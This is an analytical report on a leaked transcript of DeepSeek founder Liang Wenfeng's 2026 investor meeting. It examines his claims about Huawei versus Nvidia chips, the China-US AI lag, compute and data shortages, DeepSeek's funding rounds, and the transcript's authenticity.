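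Wu's shorter version gives the four-to-one ratio without naming the chips, and Wu reasonably objects that nobody can tell which ones Liang is comparing. In the full Chinese text, Liang goes on to specify four Ascend 950s and one GB300. Wu's version also has Liang say that the supernode matches Nvidia on price. In the full text, he immediately adds that the supernode will certainly cost more, and that he would not mind paying 50%, 100% or even 200% extra. Digital Citizen reports the same range.

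Published specifications give ratios both above and below Liang's. Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300, the processor in GB300 systems. At the low precision that AI programs often use to save time, the B300 can do 13.5 thousand trillion calculations a second, compared with 2 thousand trillion for the Ascend. The B300 reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. Cunningham also modelled how the chips would perform at actual work.

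| What is compared | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one Nvidia chip | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Answering users' requests | 2.9–3.3 | Cunningham |
| Calculation speed, equivalent number formats | about 5 | Cunningham |
| Calculation speed, 4-bit numbers | 6.75 | Epoch AI |
| Training a large model | 8–10 | Cunningham |

The ratios differ because answering users and training a model use chips differently. To answer a user, a chip spends much of its time reading the model from memory, where Huawei is only a factor of two behind. Training needs far more calculation for each piece of data, and a cluster with four times as many chips is delayed by more slow connections and broken machines. Liang's ratio therefore slightly understates how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's for answering users, and overstates it by a factor of two or more for training.

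It also depends on the version of the chip. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei was already mass-producing in early 2026, reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, a fifth of the B300's speed. The 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. Liang does not say which version DeepSeek's 16,000 chips are.

A supernode can make up for some of this. Nvidia connects 72 processors so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192, which at four to one would equal about 2,000 GB300s. But it can't give every pair of chips a full-speed link at that size, so it arranges them in racks of 64, then groups of 1,024, and data that crosses between groups may have to queue. The machine's performance depends on whether the software can keep most of the traffic local. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the measurements that would show whether it can. Liang's claim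 that the supernode would respond as quickly as Nvidia's systems was a forecast, made months before it was due to ship.

The prices fit Liang's account. Epoch AI puts a B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT, which has no authoritative price. Four Ascends would then cost $80,000, or 100% more than the Nvidia chip, in the middle of the range Liang said he could accept. If the Ascends last three years and the B300 five, as he told the investor, the four Ascends would cost nearly $27,000 per year of use and the B300 $8,000, a difference of 233%. At the training ratio of eight to ten Ascends per B300, Huawei's chips would cost four to five times as much as Nvidia's, before accounting for their shorter life.

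Liang's estimate of a two-year lag is also somewhat generous to Huawei. He compared the supernode's release in late 2026 with the release of Nvidia's GB200 in 2024. Epoch AI compares single chips and finds that the 950DT has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By that measure Huawei is about four years behind, and Epoch AI expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030. It is reasonable for Liang to compare whole machines, since DeepSeek would be buying whole machines, but Huawei's had not yet shipped when he made the comparison.

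### What a US-scale training run would need

Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or four times as many Ascend 950s (200,000). He stressed that this covered only the training run and none of the research before it. Digital Citizen gives the same two figures.

Liang did not show his working, but Cunningham's calculations allow a rough check. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory train Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in about five days. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Liang thought the largest American models used about 800 billion, or 7.7 times as many. With the same amount of training text, the computation needed grows in proportion to this number, so the larger model would take 50,000 GB300s about 38 days. That is a reasonable length for a training run, so his figure for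 Nvidia chips is believable. A lab would probably use more text for a larger model, which would lengthen the run.

The Huawei figure fits Cunningham's estimates less well. The central estimate is that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days to train K3. Scaling up in the same way gives about 94 days for 200,000 of them to train the larger model. That is about two and a half times the 38 days needed by the GB300s that Liang treated as their equal. To finish in 38 days, DeepSeek would need nearly 500,000 Ascend 950DTs.

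DeepSeek's allotment of 16,000 cards is 8% of the 200,000. At four cards to one GB300, it equals 4,000 GB300s, and Liang used this conversion when he told the investors that it was not a large amount. At Cunningham's ratio for training, it equals only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Training an 800-billion-parameter model of this kind on all 16,000 cards would take more than three years, and by then Liang would expect the cards to be too expensive to run.

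The allotment is useful for smaller models. Liang said it was enough to train DeepSeek's current generation but not the next. LongCat 2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, close to the 50 billion he mentioned for DeepSeek's present models. On Cunningham's assumptions, 16,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run of that size in about two months. Cunningham also thinks the same number of cards could plausibly answer all of DeepSeek's current API requests, but not while training a model. Liang was therefore probably right about what the cards could train, but he may have understated their value when he told the investors they did not mean very much.

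### Money or supply

Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train the largest models even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its first funding round. That is 1 million yuan (about $148,000) per chip for 50,000 GB300s. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so 50,000 of these processors would cost $2 billion, or 27% of the money raised in that round.

The remaining $108,000 per chip would have to cover servers, networking, buildings and electricity, which are expensive but unlikely to cost almost three times as much as the processors. Research does not explain the gap either, because DeepSeek could use the same chips for the experiments and then for the final training run. Cunningham estimates that the final run uses a fifth or less of all the compute that goes into a new model. If it uses a fifth and takes 38 days, the experiments and final run together would occupy the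 chips for a little over six months.

So 50 billion yuan would probably have been enough at American prices. Liang may have had much higher prices in mind, since he said cards were expensive in China, though he gave no figure. A seller who breaks the export controls will charge for the risk. He may also have been thinking of the cost of serving the model, because he added that DeepSeek could not afford to use such a cluster even if it could assemble one. Serving a model that large to millions of people would need many more chips.

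His other remarks point more clearly to a shortage of cards for sale. He told the investors that his only worry was not being able to buy enough cards, and he would have been delighted to spend 20 billion yuan in a year. That was two-fifths of the money DeepSeek had available, and at $40,000 each it would buy about 74,000 B300s, more than the 50,000 he said he needed.

Nvidia could easily make the 50,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million in 2026, so that is about three days' output. The obstacle is legal, and money helps only as far as it can buy chips through channels that avoid the rules.

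Huawei's chips are scarce because the company can't make enough of them. At Epoch AI's assumed price, 200,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost $4 billion, a little over half of the first round. They would make up more than 60% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Huawei will make many more of the 950PR, about 750,000 according to Tom's Hardware, but customers want more than that, and the price has reportedly risen by about 20%. DeepSeek's 16,000 cards would have cost around $320 million, so Liang could have paid for several times as many if Huawei had been able to supply them.

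Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* attributes the shortfall to US restrictions on chipmaking tools, but Epoch AI thinks memory is the tighter limit for now. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and Chinese companies have only begun to produce it in quantity. Huawei has been using up a stock of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The 950PR uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, which is why it reads data so much more slowly than the 950DT.

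Liang expected the shortage to continue through 2028 but doubted it would last five years. He may be right. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, up from fewer than 1 million in 2026. That would be plenty for several clusters of the size Liang described, though less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

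## What Liang said about China's lag behind the United States

Liang told the investors that Chinese AI developers were one to two years behind their American counterparts and had got that close with a twentieth of the computing power. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to a lack of compute. Later in the meeting, however, he described a shortage of labelled training data, which he said more chips would not fix.

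### One year or two

Liang never settled on a figure for the lag. Within a few sentences of the transcript, he puts it at 12 months, then at 12 to 18, then at 6 to 12, then, put simply, at two years, and finally at one to two years. Tencent's 118-item version, in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, has the same sequence. Zhang reported 12 to 18 months, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reported 6 to 18, the range covered by Liang's second and third estimates.

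Liang may have been thinking aloud, or the speech-recognition software may have misheard him. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) reproduces the text with a warning that its numbers and names may be wrong. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek said the record was genuine, but that doesn't confirm the wording of any one sentence. One to two years is the safest range to attribute to Liang because he ended on it.

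The answer also depends on which American model he had in mind. One investor asked how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning and catching up with what the Chinese text calls "MILES", "Office" and "MIS". These are probably software transcription errors for Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models. Another investor asked about "O4.7", which looks like a version of Opus. The Low Down explains MILES as DeepSeek's own training framework, but DeepSeek would hardly need to catch up with that. On the Anthropic reading, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek was fairly certain to reach the level of Opus, and that matching Mythos was only a goal.

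Liang expected a DeepSeek model with about 50 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, to end up close to a competitor whose name the software garbled, again probably Opus. But he thought the competitor's larger, unreleased model would stay well ahead until DeepSeek could train one with around 150 billion. He said that training could start at the end of 2026 if all went well, and otherwise in 2027. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, so even on the optimistic schedule DeepSeek would match it about a year late.

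He was more hopeful about what current methods can do. He said Chinese models could roughly match foreign ones at this within one or two years, and might be able to replace them in 2026. He added that this would still not be AGI.

### A twentieth of what?

The Chinese text gives DeepSeek's stock of chips as 20,000 "H equivalents" but doesn't specify the chip model. The ambiguity hardly matters if the unit is the H100, H800 or H200, because all three calculate at about the same speed. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, is only about a seventh as fast, but it would be an odd unit to choose.

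Most of these chips were only a month or two old in May, so DeepSeek probably developed V4, which it previewed in April, largely on fewer than 10,000 chips, unless it rented more. This also casts doubt on Dylan Patel's earlier guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Both figures could be right only if most of the Hopper chips were weak ones like the H20, or if DeepSeek no longer had access to them.

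Liang doesn't explain what DeepSeek or China has a twentieth of, but he may have meant the total compute of a leading lab. Twenty times DeepSeek's stock would be 400,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s if each equals two and a half H100s. By Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, Nvidia would make that many B300s in about ten days. Since a few American companies buy much of what Nvidia makes, a leading US lab probably has more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, and DeepSeek less than a twentieth as much compute as that lab.

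He may instead have meant the compute used to train one model. Engineers estimate the number of calculations in a training run as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Liang put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions. If both train on the same amount of text, the American model needs 20 times as much computation as a Chinese model with 40 billion active parameters, and 16 times as much as one with 50 billion. In that case, Liang's figure of one-twentieth repeats his point about model size.

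Outside estimates give a similar picture, though none measures exactly what Liang was describing. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, more than five months after Liang's meeting, compares one of China's largest data centers with the world's largest. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares chip production. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, their combined computing power would be about 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the American share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70%. All other countries together then had less than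 30%, so China had at most 43% as much as the United States.

| What is compared | Chinese figure as a share of the American one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute behind a leading model or lab | 5% | Liang |
| Horinger and Colossus 2, 2026 | 7% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output, 2026 | under 4% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output, 2027 | 2% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| All deployed compute, 2025 | at most 43% | Patel and colleagues |

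Comparing Huawei with Nvidia understates what Chinese labs have, because they also own Nvidia chips and can still buy some. The last row is an upper limit, since the other 30% includes Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia. Liang's figure is believable for a single lab or large site. China as a whole may well be in a better position than his figure implies, but its chips are divided among many companies.

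### What a lab does with more compute

The most direct use of compute is a larger training run. A model with more parameters can store more patterns, and more training text gives it more to learn from. But each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a lab with a twentieth of the chips can make a model much more than a twentieth as good.

Labs also need compute for experiments. Suppose a lab has 20 ideas for improving its next model, and testing each takes 1,000 chips for a week. A lab with 20,000 chips can test them all in a week, while a lab with 1,000 needs nearly five months or has to guess which ideas to skip. A lab can manage one very large training run by borrowing chips or gathering them from wherever it can, but Liang said that DeepSeek could not do enough research beforehand to make such a run worthwhile.

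He thought the lack of experiments also held researchers back. By his account, Chinese and American labs draw on much the same pool of Chinese researchers, and slightly more than half of the very best go abroad. Those who stay get to run fewer experiments, so on average they learn less. He concluded that the talent gap is really a compute gap. This plausibly explains the difference in experience, but it doesn't explain why good researchers leave, and high American pay must be part of the reason. Liang himself mentioned American salaries of $100 million, but only to say that they are small next to what the labs spend on chips.

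Finally, labs can use compute to make training data. A reasoning model can try a mathematics problem hundreds of times, a program checks the answers, and the lab trains the model on the successful attempts. An investor asked whether such data could take models beyond what humans know, and Liang thought it could. He gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 played a move that no human had ever seen.

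### Why he sees no ceiling

Liang said he believed in scaling, the idea that larger models trained with more data and compute keep getting better and gain new abilities. He said DeepSeek had built the largest models its chips could train, not the size it thought was large enough. He told the investors that people in Silicon Valley who say scaling has reached its end are talking about Silicon Valley, and that China has not come close to finding out whether it has.

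This shows that DeepSeek would benefit from more chips, but it is little evidence of whether a ceiling exists. A lab whose models are a sixteenth the size of the largest can't observe what happens at that size. When asked, Liang went further and said he saw no limit at the American level either. He gave no evidence for that, and he was relying on the same public information as everyone else.

If scaling continues, American labs will keep getting more out of their chips and DeepSeek will find the lag hard to close. DeepSeek could catch up as chips become cheaper if scaling stopped, because the American labs would be stuck at a level it can reach. Liang's confidence that scaling has no ceiling is therefore more convincing, since it was an inconvenient thing to tell his investors.

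Liang saw one advantage in being behind. He said that a lab that has to accept smaller models and later releases gets more time, and by then it knows more about which techniques work and can look for a cleverer way to do the same thing.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of quality by the same factor every year. A lab with a twentieth of the compute can reach that level once the requirement has fallen twentyfold. If that takes two years, the requirement falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and if it takes one year, the factor is 20. The slower rate is easier to believe, so a twentieth of the compute fits better with a lag of two years than with one.

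Liang's 2024 guess that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute is consistent with what he said in May. In 2024 he was comparing labs at the same point in time, but a lab that arrives a year or two later can use everything published in between.

### Half the core researchers are labelling data

Labelled data is material that someone has prepared or judged for a model to learn from. A programmer might write a task for a coding agent, along with a correct solution and tests. A lawyer might compare two answers to a legal question and explain which is better. Labs use this data mainly in post-training. In this stage, they take a model that has already learned from ordinary text and teach it to follow instructions and complete tasks.

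Liang thought data accounted for almost half of a model, and that the American lead in post-training came mainly from better labelling. He told the investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers, its most important people, were labelling data. He said this was the essential work of solving AI at the current stage.

According to The Low Down's translation, Liang said that China has no cost advantage in labelling, especially for difficult material. An expert who can write a problem that a strong model fails to solve is expensive anywhere. DeepSeek therefore did the cheaper kinds of labelling first, and its own staff did much of the work, which is surprising for a company with so few top researchers.

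He gave two explanations for the shortage, and they don't fit together well. First he said that labelling was too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital. Later, when an investor asked whether the new money would go into post-training, he said that DeepSeek would spend more on it but that money was not the bottleneck. He said Chinese labs had begun this work seriously only about six months earlier, long after OpenAI and Anthropic. According to him, DeepSeek was already expanding as fast as it could, and neither more money nor more cards would speed it up.

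The second explanation is probably closer to his view in May, because by then he was raising 50 billion yuan and could afford labellers. A company can pay outside experts to do some of the work, which frees its own researchers for other things. But people who already understand the model still have to choose the tasks, check the answers and find out whether the data improves the model.

The shortage of labelled data weakens Liang's claim that every difference comes from compute. By his own account, DeepSeek would still lack the data if it received 400,000 H100-equivalents tomorrow. The claim will look better if Chinese labs largely deal with the problem within a year, by about May 2027, as he expected. ChinaTalk contrasts this dependence on labelled data with the continual learning that Liang wants. DeepSeek's best people are therefore spending half their effort on a method he hopes to make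 less important.

### Cost and product

When an investor asked where China could do better than the United States, Liang named cost and product. He did not claim a structural advantage in anything else, including intelligence. He argued that American labs can solve a problem by adding chips, so they have never had to become good at running models cheaply. Low costs also help DeepSeek catch up, because a more efficient design lets it train a larger model on the same chips.

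Liang expected China eventually to play the same role in AI as in manufacturing, producing the most and charging the least, with products not very different in quality from American ones. ChinaTalk describes this as a token factory for the world, with the United States keeping the lead in capability for now. Liang based the forecast on China's electricity supply, which is already the largest, and on its industrial capacity, which he thought might in time include the largest output of chips.

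Epoch AI's study of Horinger also describes Chinese energy as abundant, but it adds that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones use more energy for the same work. Liang's forecast depends on Huawei overtaking Nvidia, which currently produces at least 25 times as much computing power. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to do so by 2030. Until then, Chinese labs won't have plentiful chips, so they can be cheap only by using chips more efficiently than their competitors, as DeepSeek does.

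Liang's claim about products is weaker. He said only that Chinese products would not necessarily be worse and might be better in many respects. He gave no example, and DeepSeek would be a poor one because he had deliberately left its products unfinished. He told the investors that hallucination, meaning confident but false output from a model, spoils the experience for users and could be reduced with better post-training, but was not a priority. A company competing on product would probably fix that first. He may have been thinking of ByteDance or Tencent, which have much more experience with consumer apps.

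### Too many companies building the same thing

Liang also complained that China wastes some of its compute. He said the United States has perhaps three companies building foundation models, the large general models on which other products rely. China has far too many, he said, and each does much the same work with a small share of the chips. He expected most of them to give up when profits proved lower than they had hoped, and thought two large companies and two small ones would be enough.

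The complaint is well supported. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists the division of domestic chips among many developers, along with a high defect rate, among the reasons Chinese companies struggle to train the largest models. If a single lab received all the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, 20 times DeepSeek's allotment, it could train a model with 800 billion active parameters in about two months, under Cunningham's assumptions.

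But Liang's count of American companies is too low. His three are presumably OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which he compared elsewhere in the meeting. That leaves out SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, and Meta, which also trains large models. The United States, too, has several companies doing the same work, but it can sustain the duplication because each of them can buy enough chips.

If the search for continual learning is a lucky dip, as Liang said, a smaller field would have the drawback of fewer attempts. Labs that publish their models, as DeepSeek does, also let the others build on what they find. Concentration makes most sense for very large training runs, where half a cluster is of little use, and least sense for research that needs few chips. Concentration would also suit DeepSeek, which would expect to be one of the two small companies left.

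### The case for a shorter lag, and for a longer one

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the boldest claim that China is close behind the United States. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reports that on a podcast he rejected the idea that China is two or three years behind and said America had to compete. His "nanoseconds" is a figure of speech. He knows the industry well, but he also sells chips that the US government won't let him ship to China.

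DeepSeek's own record is better evidence. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A lab that follows can skip some of the failed experiments, and it knows from its competitor's success that the search is worthwhile. If someone finds a working method for continual learning, which Liang thought would take few chips, Chinese labs might copy it just as quickly.

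The difference in model size may also be smaller than Liang said. Kimi K3 has more than 100 billion active parameters, so his figure of "tens of billions" for the largest Chinese models was either too low or soon out of date. With K3, the difference is about 8-fold rather than 16- or 20-fold.

Those who expect a longer lag point to chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's best processor will be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's to halve between 2026 and 2027, even on generous assumptions. If Chinese labs' compute likewise fell from a twentieth of the American level to a fortieth, the lag would grow by three to six months at the rates of improvement worked out above. The effect would be smaller as long as Chinese labs can still get some Nvidia chips.

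Comparing released models can also make China look closer to the United States than it is. Anthropic had a larger model than the ones it sold to the public, and Liang thought DeepSeek was much further behind that one. DeepSeek caught up quickly with R1 because o1 was based on a new idea, which DeepSeek could work out for itself. A model that is better because it is ten times larger is harder to copy, since the only way to match it soon is to get enough chips. The lag is probably a few months for ideas and well over a year for models that depend on size.

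Liang wanted to cut the lag to six months, and then to three. In the Chinese text, more compute is part of the plan, though Zhang describes the plan as narrowing the gap despite limited access to chips. DeepSeek would use a few times less compute than its American competitors instead of 20 times less. By the same rough calculation, a six-month lag would require between a fifth and a half of the American level of compute, and a three-month lag between a half and two-thirds. Liang told the investors that overtaking the Americans across the board was unrealistic while the compute gap was still tenfold or more, but that DeepSeek might do so in a few areas it focused on.

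## The second round opens and the transcript spreads, July 2026

DeepSeek was looking for more money within a month of closing its first round. On 14 July (15 July in China), The Information reported that the company was raising another 50 billion yuan and planning a possible Shanghai listing in 2027, helped by annualized revenue of between $400 million and nearly $500 million. About a week later, while investors were preparing to sign, the transcript of Liang's May meeting spread across the Chinese internet.

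### Why DeepSeek wanted more money so soon

DeepSeek probably had plenty left, because Liang had not expected to spend even half of the first round's money on chips in 2026.

Even so, its plans were getting more expensive. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, attributed the new round to surging computing costs. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, the money would pay for DeepSeek's own data centres and more AI chips. On 25 June the company had also announced it would at least double the size of every department. But much of this spending would come after 2026, so it doesn't explain the hurry.

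*China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who gave a simpler reason. The source said DeepSeek had let only a few selected backers into the first round, and others still wanted to invest. That fits the earlier report that investors had offered about twice what DeepSeek took. With a listing ahead and buyers willing to pay more, Liang had a good reason to sell shares whether or not he needed the cash.

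The revenue figure helped to justify a higher price, but it was based on roughly one very good month. The monthly revenue behind it, $33 million to $42 million, was about half of DeepSeek's total from January to July, judging by The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*.

### 10 billion yuan or 50 billion

The first reports gave different but compatible figures for the size of the round. The Information's sources expected 50 billion yuan. Fan and Li reported a target of at least 10 billion and wrote that the total could rise with the number of investors who signed. 钛媒体 wrote that the total could be several times the minimum. DeepSeek had also opened its first round with a minimum target, $300 million, and eventually raised about 25 times as much.

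Reports of the valuation differed less. Jiang reported a pre-money valuation of around $70 billion, and Fan and Li reported one of at least 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion). The figure of 500 billion yuan comes from reports in early August, when the round resumed. One of Jiang's sources had warned in July that the talks were preliminary and the valuation could change.

For existing shareholders, the size of the round mattered much more than the difference in valuation. If DeepSeek raised 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 480 billion, the new investors would own 2% of it. If it raised 50 billion, they would own 9.4%, or 9.1% at a valuation of 500 billion.

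The first investors' gain is less certain. If the first round valued DeepSeek at 400 billion yuan including the new money, as most of the evidence suggests, a price of 480 billion gave them a paper gain of 20%. But TechNews 科技新報's *DeepSeek 首輪外部集資估值逾 3,500 億人民幣* (2026) calculated a post-money valuation of about 351 billion from a filing by Korrun, a listed company that had invested through a fund, which would make the gain 37%. A company filing is better evidence than an anonymous source, but the valuation is an inference from it, and 351 billion is close to the pre-money valuation that other reports imply.

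### Moonshot and the rush to list

Other Chinese AI companies were raising money just as fast. Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, was worth $4.3 billion after a $500 million round in December 2025. In February it closed a round at a valuation of $8 billion and opened another at $17 billion on the same day. A $2 billion round in May took it past $20 billion, according to 钛媒体. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reported that by 23 July it was close to finishing a round at just over $30 billion. It planned to start raising more money immediately and to list in Hong Kong within six months.

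Moonshot's valuation had therefore risen sevenfold in about seven months, or roughly 32% a month. An increase of 20% to 37% in the month after DeepSeek's first round was in line with that rate.

Zhipu, which was already listed in Hong Kong, raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) in July by selling new shares at 13% below the market price. Its shares still rose 14% on the day it announced the sale. Zhipu was worth about a third more than the $71 billion valuation DeepSeek was seeking, so an investor who thought DeepSeek was the better lab could regard that valuation as cheap. ByteDance was discussing a loan of about $20 billion and had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to 200 billion yuan, four times the size of DeepSeek's first round.

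DeepSeek planned to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Gordon observes that companies seen as national champions tend to list on the mainland first, while Hong Kong offers easier access to foreign investors. The Shanghai exchange had also made listing easier for AI developers on 17 June, when it published guidance for them under a standard that requires neither profit nor large revenue. An applicant must have important technology of its own and at least one large model in wide use, and must disclose figures such as its number of users. DeepSeek easily meets the conditions about its models.

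钛媒体 reported that DeepSeek aimed to finish its accounts by the end of December and submit its listing application in late 2026 or early 2027. Gordon reported that it could list as early as the second quarter of 2027. 钛媒体 expected the first round's structure to cause trouble, because Tencent and the other commercial investors held their stakes through a partnership that Liang managed. Before listing, DeepSeek would have to explain to regulators how those stakes related to ordinary shares and when the investors could sell them.

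### From a recording to a 42-page file

*这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) gives the best description of the leaked document, a 42-page PDF. The PDF's header lists the source as an audio file called "deepseek 0520.m4a", 3 hours and 44 minutes long, and dates the recording to 20 May and the finished text to 16 July. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recording and an AI program then arranged the text, without marking who was speaking.

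According to Li and Wen, Liang spoke for the first two and a half hours and then took questions, and the text is 34,000 Chinese characters long. That is about 150 characters per minute of the recording. Mandarin speakers usually say 200 or more, so either the meeting had long pauses or the program cut a good part of what people said.

On 22 May, within two days of the meeting, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research before commercialization. In June, the newsletter elsewhere wrote about the four-hour meeting, and quotations from it circulated in the industry for the next month. Late on 22 July, the newsletter published 52 remarks collected from several sources in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), warning that the wording might differ slightly from the original.

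The PDF began to circulate that evening. At 10:50 the next morning, 虎嗅网 published the text under a headline attributing it to WeChat groups. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) followed at lunchtime with a selection of quotations. Tencent's technology news site published an edited version of 118 remarks, which others republished as "118 answers", although the questions had taken up only a little over an hour. In English, The Low Down translated part of the question-and-answer session, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* covered the record for American technology readers.

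The PDF was more sensitive for DeepSeek than the quotations published before it. None of elsewhere's 52 remarks mentions Nvidia or Huawei, and most are about restraint, open models and AGI. The PDF added Liang's plans for buying chips, Huawei's allotment and the "noncompliant" cards. The newsletter may have had some of this and left it out.

Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked the transcript. ChinaTalk infers that the leaker did not fully trust Liang's plan, and asks who in the audience had a reason to criticize it. The timing gives this some support, because somebody finished the text the day after news of the second round reached China. But the news would also have made more people want to read what Liang had told the first investors. The text also won Liang many admirers, so leaking it was a poor way to attack him.

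The leaker may not have attended the meeting. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that Korrun put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan Monolith fund, which then invested in DeepSeek. If a fund like this had a copy of the recording, it could have shared it with its own backers, who could have passed it on.

### Mistakes in the text and in the copies

Some of the software's mistakes are obvious. Liang describes cutting the price of a model called "DDCP", which does not exist. He probably meant V4-Pro, whose price DeepSeek had cut to a quarter. Elsewhere he mentions "V3.2 Flash", but the Flash model DeepSeek released in April was V4-Flash. The missing speaker labels are a bigger problem, since readers have to work out from context whether Liang is making a claim or an investor is putting one to him.

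Numbers are harder to check than names because a wrong number can look normal, but some of Liang's figures can be checked against each other. He estimated that a large training run needs 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, which matches his ratio of four to one. The software is unlikely to have misheard all three figures in a way that still fits. His ten-month pricing rule and sixfold return are also consistent with each other. There is no similar check for the 16,000 Ascends allotted to DeepSeek, and Liang's estimates of the lag behind the United States contradict one another.

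People who republished the text added mistakes of their own. The most serious is in an English version that multiplies sums in yuan by ten. Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so the first round appears as 500 units. A translator who reads the unit as a billion gets 500 billion yuan, but the correct figure, given by 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) among others, is just over 50 billion. The mistake matters because Liang says DeepSeek could not afford to train the largest models even with all the money it was raising, which would be absurd if it were raising 500 billion yuan (about $74 billion).

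Lin, writing for a Hangzhou newspaper on 24 July, described the meeting as recent and wrongly placed it during the second round. Liang had spoken two months earlier to investors in the first round, before DeepSeek had raised any outside money. Lin's account would lead readers to think Liang was addressing the investors who were then about to sign at a valuation of 480 billion yuan.

### Whether the transcript is genuine

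李 and 温 reported in National Business Daily on 23 July that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the meeting and called the record true and credible. DeepSeek did not reply to their questions. Two days later, Fan and Li wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the posts. Bloomberg did not call the transcript false, so the two reports don't conflict, but the public confirmation therefore came from a single unnamed investor or group of investors.

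The newspaper's copy almost certainly comes from the same transcription as the text on 虎嗅网, since both contain "V3.2 Flash", so it is not an independent record of the meeting either. Two months later, an investor can remember whether Liang talked about restraint and Huawei, but is less likely to remember whether he said 12 months or 18.

Many Chinese readers believed the transcript without confirmation because it sounded like Liang. 姚 compares it with his two interviews with Waves and finds the same habit of describing an enormous goal and a very ordinary team. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek began with little money and few GPUs, though High-Flyer already had about 10,000 A100s. But 姚 warns that the resemblance proves little. Anyone who had read the interviews could imitate the style, and readers check a text less carefully when it matches what they already believe. The AI program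 may also have made Liang's speech more orderly than it was.

News reports from before the PDF existed are better evidence. On 22 May, TMTPOST and Bloomberg Law both reported that DeepSeek was putting AGI research ahead of quick profits, as Liang does in the transcript. The garbled names also look like errors made by software transcribing a real recording. The meeting seems to have taken place, and the transcript is probably a fair record of what Liang argued. It is less reliable for his exact words and for any number he gives only once.

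### Chinese admirers and angry shareholders

The transcript spread at a bad time for Liang's reputation. Chinese internet users had called him "Saint Liang" since R1, but in July they mocked him because they had expected the finished version of V4 by mid-month and DeepSeek had not released it. 真故研究室's *从“梁圣”到“梁子”，梁文锋风评演进史* (2026) traces how his nickname rose and fell over the year. People were also reminded that he owned a hedge fund, High-Flyer, when 194 of its products applied for shares in the institutional portion of the memory-chip maker CXMT's $8 billion listing.

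Share prices were falling at the same time. The slump began in the week of 13 to 17 July, several days before the PDF appeared, so the transcript can't have caused it. An index of STAR Market companies lost 17.46% that week, according to 行业报告研究院's *幻方一个月跌22%，中国量化从“印钞机”到集体回撤，问题出在哪* (2026). The main Shanghai index went on to have its worst month since February 2022.

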